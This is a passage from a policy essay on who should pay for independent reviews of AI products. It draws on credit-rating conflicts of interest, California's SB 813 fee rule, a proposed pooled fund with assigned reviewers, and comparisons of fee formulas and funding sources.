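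Besides the fees, Levin blamed mathematical models with little data on the new kinds of mortgage, widespread fraud by lenders, and agencies too short of staff to cope with the volume. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", but Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* notes that four of the commission's members dissented from the report. The crisis alone can't show how much the client-pays model contributed.

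#### What happens when the payer changes

An older change in who paid for bond ratings allows a cleaner comparison. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers and its ratings rose to match. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

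Higher ratings could also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. Perhaps companies shared more information with an agency they were paying, or the agency could afford better analysis. The 1974 switch is therefore good evidence that who pays affects ratings, but weaker evidence that charging issuers makes ratings worse.

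More recent evidence supports the suspicion of leniency. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, examined loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's credit rating falls. Agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more than usual. This tendency was strongest for the agencies' most profitable clients. It stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, even after Moody's and S&P reached large settlements with the US government over their pre-crisis ratings. Large penalties may do little to deter leniency if agencies are still unlikely to be caught again.

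Herpfer and Maturana also found that the banks that made these loans charged extra for the conflict of interest, while investors who bought the loans later mostly did not. In AI, a large hospital group might similarly give less weight to a favourable review that the developer paid for, while a small school would take it at face value.

Having the customer pay instead of the developer would not be enough to make a review independent. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), ratings paid for by investors can be biased towards what those investors want to hear. Similarly, a school that has already bought an AI maths tutor may not want a review to find that the purchase was a mistake.

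Congress considered stopping issuers from choosing their own credit rating agencies. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to study a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to rate complex financial products, and had to introduce that system unless it found a better one. The SEC reported in December 2012 and, according to the law firm Orrick, set out three options and recommended a roundtable to discuss them. Herpfer and Maturana still describe an industry in which companies pay for their own ratings.

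### California's payment rule

California has kept the client-pays model for its independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, an IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

If the client in the earlier example also offered a $50,000 bonus for approval, leniency would be worth $250,000 to the reviewer. SB 813 bans the bonus, and the developer can't make the ordinary fee conditional on a favourable report either. But most of the incentive remains, because the client can still hire somebody else next year, and the reviewer would then lose $200,000 in future fees.

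In 2008 New York's attorney general took a similar approach with the rating agencies, which agreed to take payment for their ratings in advance. Advance payment protects an agency's fee if it gives a low rating, but the client can still hire a different agency next time.

The reference to market rates helps prevent a developer from disguising a bribe as a generous fee. It does not set a minimum, though, and a market rate can be too low for honest work, as it was in Gujarat. If developers shop around for the cheapest acceptable report, careful reviewers may have to lower their standards or leave the market.

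The state agency that writes the detailed criteria could still limit the share of income an IVO may take from one developer, or at least make the IVO publish that share. If no client provided more than 5% of its income, an IVO could survive almost any single refusal.

### The pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues would replace the client-pays model with a pooled fund. They argue that developers should pay because they profit from their products and know most about the risks, but should not choose who examines them. The fund would work as follows:

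1. A law makes developers pay in advance, with fees on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their products require. Organisations that use AI would join later.
2. A separate fund administrator collects the money. A public body approves its budget and fees, and an independent auditor checks its accounts every year.
3. Review bodies bid for each job with a plan of what they would examine and how.
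4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms picks a reviewer. It looks first at expertise, security and staffing, and compares prices only among bidders that are good enough. If several qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
5. The administrator pays when the reviewer reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, handing over the evidence and submitting the final assessment.
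6. Part of the fund stays in a protected reserve for repeat reviews and investigations after incidents. Neither the developers nor the original reviewer can veto these.

A developer can object to its reviewer if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The reviewer's fee is the same whatever it finds, because paying more for a favourable result or for additional faults would bias the review. The administrator doesn't see the findings, so it can't favour reviewers whose conclusions it likes.

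Under the plan, a strict reviewer no longer loses its client, and the reserve pays for checks that could expose a lenient reviewer. The plan also provides grants for testing methods, training and new review bodies, which could help a small group of teachers and ethicists get started.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. The administrator would belong to the same organisation that approves and supervises reviewers and sees their findings, so separate governance would help only if staff keep the two functions apart in practice. Developers could also object to every strict reviewer and accept every lenient one, so the committee should publish how often each developer objects and how often its objections succeed.

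Competitive bidding may bring back the cheap audits that made Gujarat's reports unreliable. The Gujarat trial used a fixed fee that covered the work, which is probably better for routine reviews. Bids make more sense for unusual projects, where nobody knows the cost in advance.

#### Models for the fund

Kalkar and her co-authors draw on five existing arrangements, none of which does everything the fund would need to do.

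| Model | Who pays | What separates the payer from the reviewer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors | Listed companies and securities brokers, by law | The PCAOB inspects auditors with money they don't control | Companies still hire their own auditors |
| "Skilled person" reviews, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order | The firm under review | The regulator can appoint the reviewer itself | The regulator may let the firm appoint one instead |
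| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The trust holds the money and the members' contracts | The board needs Meta to refill the trust |
| International Accord, which works to make clothing factories safer | Brands that sign, on a sliding scale | The brands pay jointly for a central office and country programmes | A brand can decline to sign |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | Separate committees oversee and review the research, independently of the sponsors | The institute depends on two sponsors |

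The PCAOB is the closest model for collecting money, because companies that don't pay face legal action. But its fees fund the supervision of auditors, and companies still pay their own auditors for the audits. In terms of the inequality, the PCAOB raises an auditor's chance of getting caught but does little to reduce the fear of losing a client.

The skilled-person reviews are closer to assignment when the regulator appoints the reviewer. They also show that a pool isn't essential, since a developer could pay for a review directly as long as somebody else chose the reviewer. This would suit an investigation after an accident better than ordinary reviews, because a regulator would have to choose a reviewer separately for each of thousands of ordinary reviews.

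Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, to last six years, or about $22 million a year. The company can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes, so an individual ruling carries little financial risk for the board. But the board still has to think about what happens when the money runs out. Meta has occasionally topped up the trust and announced more funding in May 2026, but it could have refused. A trust for AI reviewers would be safer if it had many contributors who were required to replenish it each year, well before it ran low.

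The International Accord shows that competitors can share the cost of safety work. But the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out of any voluntary scheme.

#### Sharing the cost

Whether small developers can afford to join a pool depends largely on the fee formula. Suppose three firms with revenues of $900 million, $90 million and $10 million together have to raise $10 million a year. They could pay equal shares, pay in proportion to revenue, or raise half the money by revenue and half by the number of reviews each firm needs, here 20, 15 and 5.

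| Firm's revenue | Equal shares | Revenue-based shares | Half by revenue, half by reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $3.33 million (0.4%) | $9 million (1%) | $7 million (0.8%) |
| $90 million | $3.33 million (3.7%) | $900,000 (1%) | $2.33 million (2.6%) |
| $10 million | $3.33 million (33%) | $100,000 (1%) | $675,000 (6.8%) |

The percentages show each payment as a share of the firm's revenue. Equal shares would take a third of the smallest firm's revenue and probably close it. Every firm could afford revenue-based shares, but the largest would pay 90% of the budget. If the scheme were voluntary, that firm could withdraw its $9 million, which would give it a great deal of influence even without a vote. A legal duty to pay removes this threat, although the firm could still lobby to change the law.

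Revenue is also a poor measure of risk. A large company that predicts bread sales would subsidise a small one whose companion app needs repeated review. The mixed formula partly corrects this and makes a developer consider the cost of reviewing its products, but the smallest firm then pays almost seven times its revenue-based share. A reasonable compromise would be to charge firms above a certain revenue by workload and cap the fee for those below it.

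### Public money, donations and insurers

Taxpayers could pay for reviews instead. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. It doesn't depend on developers' fees. Public money suits research into testing methods, which benefits everyone, and reviews of products from charities or small public bodies. Public funding is harder to justify for the routine review of a profitable product, since the public would be paying to check a risk that a company chose to take.

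A public budget can also shrink quickly. The British institute's US counterpart has substantially fewer resources, and staff cuts have already slowed federal oversight of medical ethics boards. The Health Effects Institute has some protection because it receives both public and industry money, so neither sponsor alone can end its work.

Donations let an evaluator such as METR refuse company fees, though donors can lose interest. The evaluator may still need the developer's permission to see its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this can put evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that would cost them access. Future access then replaces future fees in the inequality. A legal right to the necessary evidence could solve this problem, which donations can't.

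The proposal also suggests that insurers could pay for audits. An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has reason to want an accurate report. But it has little reason to look for harms that are unlikely to lead to a claim, such as an AI maths tutor discouraging weaker pupils. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for safety and security audits than for ethics reviews.

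*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for more research on these payment models and doesn't recommend any of them, because there is so little evidence on how well they work. A state that pilots independent verification could provide some of that evidence. It could let half of the participating developers choose their reviewer, randomly assign reviewers to the other half, and have a second team recheck a sample from both groups, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

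### Objections to a pool

One objection is that a pool would be bureaucratic, because it needs fee rules, a committee, an appeals process, yearly audits and a public body to approve the budget. If administration cost $1.5 million a year, it would use up 15% of a $10 million fund but only 1.5% of a $100 million one. A pool for a single small state would therefore be poor value, and several states would do better to share one.

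Assigning reviewers also takes time, which matters to a twelve-person firm waiting to launch its first product. But Gujarat's software shows that the process can be simple for routine cases. A computer could pick at random from the qualified reviewers on the day an application arrives, leaving difficult cases to the committee.

Political control is a more serious concern. A government that wants a surveillance system approved could appoint a friendly committee, or cut the fund's budget after an embarrassing report. Keeping the supervising organisation at some distance from the government would help, as would selecting reviewers at random so that officials can't pick compliant ones. Neither measure would stop a legislature from abolishing the fund. Under the client-pays model, a developer can hire a reviewer whom the government dislikes, and a pool should still let developers pay for additional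 reviews themselves.

A reviewer that can't lose its client also has less reason to answer emails, meet deadlines or explain its decisions clearly. Competition improved service at medical ethics boards, and some competition for quality survives even in weak markets. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, although this was clearly not enough to prevent dishonest audits.

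A pool can reward good service without rewarding leniency. The administrator could ask developers to rate a reviewer's punctuality and clarity before they learn the decision, and consider the ratings when assigning the next job. It could also reduce the fee when a reviewer misses a milestone. Longer assignments would help too, because a new reviewer has to learn how the developer's system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year for complicated audits. An AI developer could keep the same reviewer for three years and then be required to change, which would avoid most of the repeated learning and still prevent the relationship from becoming permanent.

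### What developers can do without a pool

No US state has created such a fund, so most developers who want an outside review will have to pay for it themselves. They could still make it easier for the reviewer to refuse by signing a three-year contract that they can't cancel because of a decision they dislike. In the earlier example, such a contract would initially protect $300,000 of the $400,000 in future fees. Leniency would then be worth 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000, the same as the expected penalty. The pressure would return as renewal approached, unless both sides agreed from the start not to renew.

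The developer could also let somebody else choose the reviewer. A group of schools considering the maths tutor could pick from a list of accredited bodies before any of them commits to buying it, and the developer would pay a fee set in advance. The schools would have a reason to choose carefully, since their pupils would have to use the tutor. The published report should state who chose the reviewer, who paid, how much, and what share of the reviewer's income came from the developer.
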